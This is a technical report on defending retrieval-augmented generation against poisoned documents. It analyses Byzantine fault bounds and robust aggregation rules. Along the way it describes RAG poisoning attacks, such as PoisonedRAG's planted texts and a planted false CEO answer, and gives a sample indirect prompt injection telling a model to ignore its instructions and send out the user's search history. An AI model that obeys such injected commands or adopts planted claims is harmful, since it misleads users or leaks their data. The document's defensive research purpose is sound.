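# Byzantine-robust aggregation of retrieved passages: can it withstand a minority of poisoned documents?

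## What robust aggregation of passages is meant to do

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents fetched when each question arrives. Google's AI Overviews, Microsoft's Bing and Perplexity all work this way. A language model on its own is limited to its training data, so its information goes out of date, and it sometimes invents facts that it lacks. Fetched documents help with both problems, but anyone who can get a document into the collection can try to plant an answer. Robust aggregation is one proposed defence, which combines the passages, or the answers drawn from them, using a rule whose result a limited number of malicious passages cannot overturn.

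### From question to answer

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides a RAG system into a collection of documents (the corpus), a retriever and a generator. The system first turns every document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts have embeddings that are close together. When a user asks a question, the system computes an embedding for it too, and the retriever returns the k texts with the closest embeddings, ranked by similarity. Most systems split long documents beforehand, so the retriever returns k passages rather than whole documents. The system then adds these passages to the question, and the generator, a language model, writes an answer from the combined text.

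Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, write the last step as

$$r = \mathrm{LLM}(i \oplus q \oplus p_1 \oplus \dots \oplus p_k)$$

where r is the response, i the instruction to the model, q the question and p₁ to pₖ the passages. The sign ⊕ means joining texts end to end. Nothing in this formula caps the influence of a single passage. The model reads p₃ together with everything else, and if p₃ is more detailed or more official-looking than its neighbours, the model may follow it against all the others. In Xiang and colleagues' illustration, one malicious passage out of six takes over the answer. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes a similar case with the model GPT-5-thinking, which preferred a planted document about a plane crash, complete with fabricated citations to US aviation authorities, to genuine news reports. Adding correct documents weakens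 such an attack less than one would hope: in one of *MIRAGE*'s tests a single planted document still succeeded in 63% of cases against five correct ones, down from 78% against one.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the threat model that much later work adopts. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts to the corpus so that the system will give that answer. In their example, the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the planted answer is "Tim Cook". The attacker can add documents but cannot alter the retriever or the language model. Each planted text must therefore be close enough to the question for the retriever to pick it, and must then lead the model to the wrong answer. Zou and colleagues write each text in two parts, one for each requirement.

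A poisoned passage is one that an attacker wrote or altered to push a chosen answer. The attacker controls f of the k retrieved passages. A clean passage is one that no attacker wrote or altered, though it may still be wrong, outdated or irrelevant.

Zou and colleagues note that an attacker can plant passages by editing Wikipedia, hosting a website, posting fake news, or working inside the company whose files the system searches. *DenialRAG* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who can edit one public paragraph or create one indexed page but cannot reliably control several coordinated documents. A single page can be enough to change a chatbot's answer. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that BBC reporter Thomas Germain put a page on his own website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs, and that answers from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini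 then described him as good at it. People who do this in earnest usually have a commercial motive. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes companies that publish rankings with themselves in first place, which ChatGPT then cites.

Almost nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists, so there was no honest majority of pages to contradict Germain. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports an experiment that also lacked an honest majority. Researchers posted about a concept they had made up, and four AI search tools cited it within a week, though most of the other topics they tried did not catch on. Aggregation can help only where clean passages exist and the retriever finds them.

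Researchers who want guarantees usually assume a stronger attacker than any of these. The attacker in Xiang and colleagues' work knows the defence, the model and the user's question, and can place a limited number of malicious passages at any rank. Researchers assume such a strong attacker because many defences that survived the attacks their designers tried have fallen to an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the poisoned passages around it.

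### False claims and injected instructions

There are two types of poisoned passage, and which defences could work depends on the type. A passage may state something false, such as that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain, or it may contain a command to the model, such as to ignore its earlier instructions and send the user's search history to some address. The second type is usually called indirect prompt injection. It works because the system inserts retrieved documents into the prompt automatically and the model may treat them as trusted context, as the survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers the two types under separate headings, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) calls its method "declarative misinformation" to distinguish it from injected commands.

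Injected instructions are easier to recognise than false claims, which have no distinctive form, because commands to a machine look out of place in an ordinary article. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small model to read the question and the retrieved text together and flag content at odds with what the user wanted. The model caught 99.4% of the attacks in a test set made by the same process as its training data. But it flagged only two of 300 passages of the *PoisonedRAG* kind, which contain no commands and are malicious only because they are false, and a keyword filter flagged none of them.

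The rest of this report therefore deals mainly with false claims. Aggregation also offers some protection against injected instructions if the model reads the passages separately, because a command can then affect only the answer drawn from its own passage. But outvoting that answer does not undo the harm if the command has already made the model leak data.

### The hope borrowed from fault-tolerant computing

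Engineers who need a reliable computer can run the same calculation on several processors and take the majority result, so that one broken processor does no harm. A component that fails but keeps sending answers is harder to handle than one that goes silent. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates this with a story about generals who have to reach a common decision, though some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a component may behave in any way, including the most harmful one.

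A poisoned passage can be treated as a Byzantine fault because its author can write anything. The designer then does not have to predict the next attack, only to assume a limit on f, the number of poisoned passages. The usual assumption is an honest majority, meaning that the attacker controls fewer than half of the inputs. The hope is that a suitable aggregation rule, which combines the k passages or the answers drawn from them into one result, will then let the honest majority outvote the poisoned passages, whatever they contain.

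Robust aggregation requires the system to keep passages separate before combining their results. Xiang and colleagues split the k passages into small groups, have the model answer from each group, and then combine the answers. A poisoned passage corrupts only its own group's answer, which limits its influence. When all the passages are joined in one prompt, that influence has no limit.

The analogy fits honest passages less well than poisoned ones. Majority voting among computers assumes, as Lamport and colleagues point out, that "all the nonfaulty processors will produce the same output". Processors do so because they run the same calculation on the same input. Honest passages have different authors, who wrote at different times and for different purposes, so they may disagree. Lamport and colleagues also observe that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only when the loyal generals are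 almost evenly split, in which case neither decision could be called bad. But when someone asks for a date, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so swaying a close vote can produce an error. The formal bounds therefore depend on how much the clean passages agree as well as on the limit on f.

### Two reasons for doubt

Poisoned text is plausible, and readers do not reliably notice it. For *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) had a language model write passages whose opening sentence contains both the question and the false answer. The rest of each passage repeats the question's key terms in a neutral encyclopedic tone without ever giving the correct answer. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports a test of a different attack, in which ten annotators with a research background in language processing marked 14.7% of the poisoned documents as suspicious,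 against 7.3% of benign ones. With 150 documents of each kind, the difference falls just short of statistical significance, but the rate still doubled, so the result is weak evidence that the two kinds are indistinguishable. It does show that the annotators failed to flag about 85% of the poisoned documents. Detection looks harder in specialised fields. *VerTox* (2026) includes a false account of the term "Fair Tax" that would seem sound to anyone without a knowledge of tax policy, and a ranking model scored it above the genuine document.

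A plain vote handles polished poisoned passages better than a single prompt containing all the passages does, because each passage gets only one vote, however polished it is. But a builder cannot expect a filter to remove most of the poisoned passages before the vote. Rules that discard outliers have a further limitation, since they work only if the poisoned passages differ from the rest in a way the rule can measure.

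The other doubt is that clean passages can also be wrong. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), annotators read real search results, mostly from Google's top ten, for 458 questions. The results conflicted for 62 questions because some were out of date, and for 5 because at least one was inaccurate. One page gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, which began on 4 April and ended on 30 May. Together, these errors affected about one question in seven. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the figure for ordinary queries may well be lower.

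Clean passages can also be copies of one another. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article at another outlet. They treat this as a lower bound because their sample held only about 28% of the collection, so many matching articles were missing from it. Most of the copying came from ordinary newsroom practice, namely agency stories, syndication and content shared between titles with the same owner. If an agency gets a year wrong, every copy of its story adds a vote for the wrong year.

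How much are such votes worth? Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for numerical estimates. If n sources have normally distributed errors of equal variance, and ρ is the correlation between any two of those errors, the sources carry as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five sources with ρ = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or fewer than two. A vote on a year is not a normally distributed estimate, so the formula indicates only the size of the effect, but the effect is large.

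Counting each source once is the obvious fix, but Shao and colleagues show that it discards evidence when reports from the same source make partly independent errors. Finding the copies is an even bigger problem. The detector that Metales and colleagues used recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Merging near-duplicates would therefore favour an attacker, whose five paraphrases would keep five votes while five honest reprints would be reduced to one. Even reports that weren't copied from each other can repeat the same mistake.

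### A running example

In an invented example that later sections will reuse, a user asks, "In what year did the Arden bridge open?" The right answer is 1932. The retriever returns ten passages, all clean.

| Ranks | Year given | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1932 | correct |
| 3, 7 | 1923 | an old error, repeated |
| 5, 9, 10 | none | do not say when the bridge opened |

In a plain vote, each passage that names a year counts as one vote for that year, passages that name no year are ignored, and the year with the most votes wins. With no attack, 1932 wins by five votes to two.

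The example favors the defender in two ways. First, the answer is a year, so matching answers are easy to count, whereas a simple count would treat "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" as different answers. Second, only three of the ten passages give no answer, whereas *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites an earlier study in which about 70% of the passages returned by a commercial search engine did not contain the answer. The number of passages stays at ten, so any that an attacker gets into the results push out the same number from the bottom of the ranking.

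Anyone who builds such a defence, or judges a claim that one works, must determine which fault bound applies to a single system reading k passages, how large f (the number of poisoned passages) can realistically become, and how far the clean passages agree on the truth for the questions that matter. Those answers narrow the choice of aggregation rule. The next step is to find the point at which an attacker who knows the rule can still beat it.

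## Decide which fault bound applies

Papers on robust aggregation cite several limits on the number of bad inputs a system can survive: fewer than a third, fewer than half, or a share that shrinks as the dimension of the data increases. All are correct, but they apply to different problems.

Each bound relates f, the number of inputs the attacker controls, to n, the number of inputs the rule combines. When the model answers from each passage separately, n equals k, the number of retrieved passages. When it answers from small groups, as in Xiang and colleagues' design, n is the number of groups. A majority vote over ten separate passages can withstand four poisoned ones, but only two if the system reads the same ten passages in five pairs.

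### What a bound promises

Agreement alone is easy to reach, since an engineer could program every computer in a network to output "retreat" whatever happens. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, study the extra requirement that rules out such empty solutions. Researchers call it validity, and it specifies which results are acceptable given what the honest participants proposed. It comes in several versions:

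- Weak validity: if every participant is honest and all propose the same value, that value must be the result.
- Strong validity: if all the honest participants propose the same value, only that value can be the result, whatever the others do.
- Correct-proposal validity: the result must be a value that at least one honest participant proposed.
- Convex-hull validity: the result must lie in the convex hull of the honest values, which for plain numbers means between the smallest and the largest of them.

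Weak validity is useless against poisoning because its guarantee holds only when no passage is malicious. Each of the other validity conditions has its own fault bound. None of them guarantees a true answer. If every clean passage gives the same wrong year, strong validity requires the system to return that year.

### Why agreement takes more than two-thirds

The one-third limit comes from "The Byzantine Generals Problem" by Lamport and colleagues. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and anyone, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. The sender of a message completely controls its contents.

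One of three people, a commander and two lieutenants, is a traitor. In the first case, the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander told him to. In the second case, the commander is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order to Lieutenant 1, who has now received the same two messages as in the first case and so must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey his order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

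The result extends to larger groups. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could borrow it, each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor would then control f parts, which the method can handle, so three generals could cope with one traitor after all. Since they cannot, any method needs

$$n \geq 3f + 1.$$

Ten participants can therefore tolerate three traitors. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit holds even when the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

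Four generals can tolerate one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander told him, then takes the majority of the three values he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three values, so they reach the same decision even if those values all differ.

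Three generals fail because a traitor can tell different people different things and nobody can prove which of them is lying. Signatures remove much of that power. If the commander must sign his orders, a lieutenant cannot alter them, and a commander who signs two different orders exposes himself. With signatures, Lamport and colleagues' method for passing on one commander's order works with any number of traitors. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, gives the requirement as 2f + 1 processors with signatures and 3f + 1 without. An honest majority still matters when the parties go on to vote, because signatures show who sent a value but not whether it is right.

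Even the limits for signed messages depend on details of the setting. A 1983 result tolerates up to 99% adversaries, while other work proves that agreement is impossible above 50% under what look like the same conditions. In *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, Sridhar, Tas and colleagues trace the difference to assumptions about the clients that read the result, such as whether they are always online and whether they communicate. The limits also depend on timing. If messages can be late by an unknown amount, as on the internet, a slow participant looks the same as a silent traitor. Civit and colleagues prove that when at least a third of the participants in such a network are faulty (n ≤ 3f), agreement is possible only under validity requirements so loose that some fixed answer is always acceptable.

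### Why one trusted reader escapes the one-third limit

An ordinary RAG system has one program that collects the passages and applies the aggregation rule. If the operator trusts that program, the three-general problem does not arise. A poisoned passage may contain any false claim, but different recipients cannot receive different versions of it, because the program is the only recipient.

*Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) describes a standard method for reaching agreement. Each participant broadcasts its value using a protocol that leaves every honest participant with the same list, then outputs the most frequent value on that list. The broadcast step requires 3f + 1 participants when messages carry no signatures. A single trusted reader already has the list, so it needs only the vote, where an honest majority can be enough.

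The reader must, however, read each passage only once. Lamport and colleagues note that two processors reading a working clock as it advances can get different times. Someone can likewise edit a web page between two visits, and a hostile server can send one text to the program that builds the index and another to the program that fetches the page for the model. If one component of a RAG system checks a page and another fetches it again to answer from it, the attacker can again show each a different text. The system can prevent this by saving one copy when it retrieves the passage and using that copy in every later step.

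*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which has several language-model agents vote, also uses 2f + 1, but it justifies the figure by treating model errors as crash faults, meaning failures without malice. That assumption may suit accidental model errors, but poisoned passages are malicious by definition. A defence against them can use 2f + 1 only because its reader is trusted.

### When several organisations share the decision

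The one-third limit applies again when several organisations must agree on a result and none of them may act as the trusted reader. Hospitals that pool clinical notes might be in this position. A system that combines many sources does not necessarily face the limit, even if its designers call it Byzantine-tolerant.

*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCollaRAG, in which a central server sends each question to many sources. The server builds a graph that links similar documents, and a neural network uses the graph to give each document a credibility score between 0 and 1. A language model checks borderline documents for violations of common sense. The server then drops low-scoring documents and updates a running reliability score for each source. Because every source reports to this one server, Wang and colleagues assume only that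 fewer than half of the sources are malicious.

The honest majority is not the only assumption behind their guarantee. Their theorem says that the risk of misjudging a document is at most

$$\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)e^{-\gamma}$$

where γ is the margin by which the network separates malicious documents from benign ones, and ε is the probability that it fails to do so. The bound is therefore small only if the two kinds are separable. Wang and colleagues support that premise with a plot of documents made by the *PoisonedRAG* method, which form a tight cluster of their own. They also designed an attack that varies its tactics from document to document, and a similar plot shows its documents scattered among the benign ones.

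The results show the same weakness. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions, with the model DeepSeek-V3, the system's failure rate was 16% under *PoisonedRAG* and 27% under the more varied attack. Wang and colleagues count every answer that a judging model marks wrong as a failure, including errors the attacker did not intend. Without any filter, the failure rate under the varied attack was 65%, so the system helps a great deal. Still, the bound offers little guidance about an attacker whose documents resemble the honest ones. The threat model also assumes that malicious sources act independently, but one person who plants five passages will naturally coordinate them.

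*TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) comes closer to a system without a trusted reader. A committee of experts scores each document before anyone can retrieve it, and a cryptographic method combines the hidden scores and reveals only the total. The system records the results on blockchains so that outsiders can check them. Liu and colleagues assume an honest majority, or some other honest threshold, within each group that must agree. If ten organisations ran such a group over a network with unpredictable delays, Civit and colleagues' result would limit the corrupt members to three. Even then, Liu and colleagues stress that a document with a high score has the committee's endorsement but may still be false.

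Language models that negotiate in prose can fail to agree even when enough of them are honest. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) reports that a single Byzantine agent made agreement among such agents collapse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) finds failures even where n is comfortably above 3f, and restores agreement on fully connected networks by adding a classical filter to the agents' own decisions. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, so the participants still have to run one. Putting one agent in charge of coordination can cause long delays. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), a malicious leader that fails to win a majority forces the group to start again under a new leader, and there may be several such leaders in a row. An operator who can appoint one trusted reader avoids these problems.

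### A vote when the honest passages agree

With one trusted reader, the bound for a plain vote takes one line to derive. If all n − f honest inputs give the same answer, that answer wins whenever n − f is greater than f, so the rule needs

$$n \geq 2f + 1.$$

Ten passages can therefore tolerate four poisoned ones, with six honest votes against four. Five poisoned passages can force a tie.

The derivation assumes that every honest passage votes. A passage that doesn't mention the opening date of the Arden bridge adds no honest vote, like a component that has gone silent. If s clean passages give no answer, the requirement becomes n ≥ 2f + s + 1. With three silent passages out of ten, the largest safe f falls from four to three. With seven silent passages, which would match the 70% figure that *Don't Pick a Winner* cites, it falls to one.

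Disagreement among the clean passages lowers the limit further. Suppose an attacker gets three passages into the results for the Arden bridge, pushing out the three lowest-ranked. Of the remaining clean passages, four give the year as 1932, two wrongly give 1923 and one gives no year. If the attacker's passages also give 1923, the wrong year wins by five votes to four.

### When honest passages may give different answers

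When honest passages disagree, the weaker guarantee that at least one honest passage supports the winning answer may still be useful. Fitzi and Garay (2002) studied this requirement for computers that must agree among themselves, and called it strong consensus in *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus*. It is the same as correct-proposal validity, and it can require far more honest inputs than a vote in which the honest inputs all agree.

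Suppose that a question has m possible answers, counting those that only an attacker would give. If n inputs each vote for one of them, the most popular answer must receive at least n/m votes. The attacker has only f votes, so the winner is sure to have an honest supporter if n/m is greater than f, or

$$n > mf.$$

The condition is also necessary. If n ≤ mf, the n − f honest votes can be split among m − 1 answers with at most f votes each. The attacker then puts all f poisoned votes on the remaining answer, which at least ties for first place although no honest passage supports it.

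For a yes-or-no question this gives the same limit as before, so ten passages can tolerate four poisoned ones. The limit falls to three with three possible answers, two with four, and one with five. With ten possible answers a single poisoned passage can force a tie, because every honest passage may give a different answer. Neiger (1993), in *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, found that when computers have to agree without a trusted reader, the number that must remain correct also depends on how many values are possible.

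Most questions to a RAG system, such as those asking for a name or a cause, have no fixed list of answers. This leaves m unbounded, so a vote has no guarantee unless the designer can show that honest passages tend to agree. A system can also refuse to answer unless some answer receives more than f votes. Any answer the system gives then has the support of at least one honest passage, however large m is, but in the worst case the system gives no answer.

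An honest supporter may of course be wrong, like the two passages that give 1923. A more useful promise compares how much honest support each answer has. *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003) calls for a result such that no other value has more than δ extra honest supporters. A plain vote with one trusted reader achieves this with δ = f. Let the winner have h₁ honest votes and a₁ from the attacker, and let some rival have h₂ and a₂. The winner has at least as many votes in total, so

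$$h_2 - h_1 \leq a_1 - a_2 \leq f.$$

The right answer therefore wins whenever it leads every rival by more than f honest votes. This condition does not involve m, and the designer can measure the lead among clean passages.

### Estimating a number

When passages report a quantity, such as a price or a temperature, the system can estimate it from all the reported values instead of choosing one. In robust statistics, the usual measure of how well such an estimate withstands bad data is the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, credit the finite-sample version to Donoho (1982) and to Donoho and Huber (1983).

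The ordinary mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, because one sufficiently extreme value can move it anywhere. (Some texts, such as *Robust estimators*, define the breakdown point as the largest share of bad inputs that cannot do this, which makes it 0 for the mean.) The median is the middle value of the sorted inputs, or the average of the two middle values if n is even. It stays within the range of the honest values until half of the inputs are bad. A trimmed mean discards the b largest and b smallest values and averages the rest. It tolerates b bad inputs, since any extreme values among them are discarded, but b + 1 bad inputs can move it anywhere.

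Suppose that seven clean passages give the values 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, 105 and 106, and that three poisoned passages all give 500:

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the seven clean values | 103 |
| Mean of all ten | 222.1 |
| Trimmed mean, one discarded at each end | 202.6 |
| Trimmed mean, three discarded at each end | 104.5 |
| Median | 104.5 |

Raising the poisoned values from 500 to five million would change neither the median nor the heavier trimmed mean. The lighter trimmed mean fails because it leaves two of the three poisoned values in the average. The median fails when half the values are poisoned. With five clean values from 100 to 104 and five poisoned values of 500, the two middle values are 104 and 500, so the median is their average, 302.

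Below the breakdown point an attacker can still do some damage. In the example the three poisoned values move the median from 103 to 104.5. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, sets out the standard model for studying such shifts, due to the statistician Peter Huber. A share 1 − ε of the data comes from an honest distribution F₀, and a share ε comes from any distribution H that the adversary likes:

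$$F = (1-\varepsilon)F_0 + \varepsilon H.$$

If the honest data are normally distributed and the attacker places every bad value far to the right, the median shifts by b standard deviations, where (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, ε is the fraction of bad data and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift is 0.32 standard deviations when 20% of the data are bad, 0.97 at 40% and about 2.06 at 49%. A builder who knows only that the median has a breakdown point of one half might therefore underestimate the harm from smaller fractions of bad data.

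More data of the same kind does not remove this error. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed a system in which N machines each hold s data points and a share α of the machines is malicious. Leaving aside constants and the effect of dimension, the error of a trimmed mean is on the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sN}}.$$

Adding machines shrinks the second term but does not change the first as long as α stays the same. There is also a proof that no method can achieve a better order of error. In distributed learning, an engineer can reduce the first term by giving each machine more data, but a retrieval system cannot make a web page more accurate. Retrieving 100 passages instead of ten therefore does not remove the damage from poisoning if the same share of them is poisoned.

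### Estimating a vector

Some defences combine the passages' embeddings instead of answers. These embeddings often have 768 dimensions, and the fault bounds for combining them depend on what the defence must guarantee.

The strictest guarantee is that the result lies in the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For three points in two dimensions, the hull is the triangle between them. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) proves that n participants, up to f of them faulty, can agree on a point in the honest hull only if n is at least the larger of 3f + 1 and (d + 1)f + 1, where d is the number of dimensions. A trusted reader removes the 3f + 1 condition. The (d + 1)f + 1 condition remains because it does not depend on faulty participants sending different values to different recipients.

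Tolerating even one bad input in d dimensions takes at least d + 2 inputs. In two dimensions, for example, three points are too few. Suppose they form a triangle and one of them, nobody knows which, is bad. The result must lie in the convex hull of the two good points, which is the side between them. Since any of the three points could be bad, the result would have to lie on all three sides, and no point does. The same argument applies to d + 1 points in d dimensions.

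In 768 dimensions, this bound requires 770 passages to tolerate one poisoned embedding. Ten passages could tolerate one only in eight dimensions or fewer. Ten points span at most nine dimensions, but even nine dimensions require eleven points.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately doesn't avoid the problem, because the result can lie outside the hull of the honest vectors even without an attack. Vaidya and Garg give an example with three honest vectors, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), each a set of probabilities adding up to 1. The coordinate-by-coordinate median is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which is within the honest range on every coordinate but lies outside the hull because it adds up to only 1/2.

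A weaker promise is that the attacker cannot drag the result arbitrarily far away. The geometric median, the point z with the smallest total distance to the inputs, fulfils it:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - z \rVert.$$

Each input pulls on z with the same force at any distance. If z were very far from the honest vectors, all n − f of them would pull it back in almost the same direction, and f poisoned vectors could hold it there only if f were at least n/2. Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw (1991) showed that the breakdown point is about one half in any number of dimensions. With ten embeddings, four poisoned ones can therefore shift z, but not arbitrarily far.

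Other ways of extending the median to vectors tolerate a smaller fraction of corrupted points. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) studies estimates that do not depend on the choice of coordinates, even if one axis is stretched. In d dimensions, its version of the median is guaranteed to tolerate only a fraction 1/(d + 1), though it can reach 1/3 when the data are symmetric. Several methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest cannot exceed 1/(d + 1). In 768 dimensions that is about 0.13%, far less than one passage in ten. The geometric median does better partly because it lacks this independence, so stretching an axis changes which point it selects.

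### Krum and Bulyan

*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, a rule for distributed learning, where many machines compute updates to one model and some may send harmful ones. Given n vectors, of which up to f may be bad, Krum adds up each vector's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the vector with the smallest total. The rule requires n ≥ 2f + 3, which ensures that every total includes the distance to at least one honest vector. With ten inputs it can tolerate three bad ones, and each total then covers five neighbours.

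In high dimensions, an attacker can exploit the reliance on total distance. Honest vectors differ slightly on each of d coordinates, and these differences add up to a distance that grows with √d. A poisoned vector can match the others on most coordinates and concentrate the same total distance in one. In 768 dimensions, that coordinate can be off by roughly 28 times the usual variation without making the vector's total distance unusual.

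El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described this weakness in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) and proposed Bulyan as a remedy. Bulyan applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f vectors. Then, for each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f values closest to the median. It needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so with ten inputs it can tolerate only one bad one, and it selects eight vectors and averages six values per coordinate.

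The guarantees for both rules concern the progress of training. Krum guarantees that the chosen update points, on average, in roughly the right direction if the honest updates are independent estimates of the same quantity and do not vary too much. Retrieved passages are not independent estimates of one quantity, because they cover different aspects of a subject and some are copies of others. If a designer uses Krum on embeddings, its limit on f still applies but its guarantee does not.

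### Why a near miss matters for facts

If the true value is 103 degrees, an estimate of 104.5 may be good enough, but a close answer to a factual question can still be wrong. With no attack, the seven clean passages that date the Arden bridge have a mean of 1929.4. That is closer to the correct year, 1932, than the old error of 1923, but it is still wrong, and no passage supports it. Convex-hull validity would allow it, along with any year from 1923 to 1932.

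The median of the same seven years is 1932, because more than half of them are correct. But a median requires values that can be ordered, and answers to "Who designed the bridge?" can't be. Embeddings let a program calculate a median or a mean for any text, but the resulting point may not correspond to any statement, let alone a true one. The bounds for votes therefore apply to facts, even though the bounds for estimates often look more generous.

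### What remains possible past one half

No rule that relies only on the passages can guarantee the right answer once half of them are poisoned. Suppose five honest passages give the year as 1932 and five poisoned ones give 1923. If the poisoned passages resemble honest ones closely enough, the same ten texts could also appear when 1923 is right and the passages giving 1932 are poisoned. Any rule gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

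A system can still return a short list that includes the right answer. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) proved results of this kind for statistical estimation, a setting now known as list-decodable learning. If only a share α of the data is reliable, their method returns on the order of 1/α candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. With voting, if seven of ten passages are poisoned and the three clean ones all give the right answer, that answer gets at least three votes. At most three answers can get three or more of the ten votes, so a list of all such answers is short and includes the right one.

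To choose from the list, the system needs information that the attacker does not control. Charikar and colleagues also consider using a small set of verified data for this purpose. A RAG system might consult an official register or ask the user to decide, so that the decision no longer depends on how many passages support each answer.

### The bounds for ten passages

The figures in the table apply only under the stated assumptions, and a larger f may come with a weaker guarantee. For example, the geometric median tolerates as many poisoned passages as a vote in which all honest passages agree, but it guarantees only that the error is bounded.

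| Rule | Promise | Assumption | Largest f at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten parties | All honest parties reach the same result | No trusted reader and no signatures; n ≥ 3f + 1 | 3 |
| Plain vote, honest passages unanimous | The honest answer wins | One trusted reader, and every clean passage answers; n ≥ 2f + 1 | 4 |
| Plain vote, five possible answers | The winner has an honest supporter | One trusted reader, and every passage answers; n > 5f | 1 |
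| Median or geometric median | The result cannot move arbitrarily far | Inputs are numbers or vectors; n ≥ 2f + 1 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean, three discarded at each end | The result cannot move arbitrarily far | Inputs are numbers; f ≤ 3 | 3 |
| Krum | The update points roughly the right way on average | Honest vectors are independent estimates of one quantity; n ≥ 2f + 3 | 3 |
| Bulyan | As for Krum, with less room to distort one coordinate | As for Krum; n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 |
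| Point in the honest convex hull | The result is a weighted average of honest vectors | 768 dimensions; n ≥ 769f + 1 | 0 |

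## Estimate how many retrieved passages an attacker can control

Every bound for ten passages takes f as given, so a builder has to estimate it separately. A data-centre engineer can estimate how many machines will fail together because the company owns them and records their faults. An attacker, however, chooses how many poisoned passages to write, so an estimate of f has to start from where the attacker can publish and how the retriever ranks those passages.

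### A tiny share of the corpus can fill the results

An attacker's share of the whole corpus is a poor guide to f, which counts only retrieved passages. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions from Natural Questions, whose corpus holds 2,681,468 texts taken from Wikipedia. For each question they planted five texts, about 0.0002% of the corpus, and the system retrieved five passages. Because the attacker wrote each text to match its question, an average of 96% of the top five passages were poisoned, whereas random retrieval would return even one of the five planted texts for only about one question in 107,000. The model PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions.

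A larger corpus did not dilute the attack. When Zou and colleagues used 21,015,324 passages, nearly eight times as many, 95% of the top five were still poisoned and the attack still succeeded for 95% of the questions. Extra passages protect a question only if some of them are about its subject. A builder should therefore assume that an attacker who knows the question and plants N texts will control N of the k retrieved passages, or all k if N exceeds k.

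Less careful attackers do somewhat worse. When Zou and colleagues left out the part of each text meant to attract the retriever, the texts filled 48% of the top five on Natural Questions and 36% on MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions, but 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. *CiteShade* (2026) reports a similar gap in a corpus of about 500 documents, where fluent malicious documents reached the top five 97% of the time and single-sentence templates only 26% to 39%.

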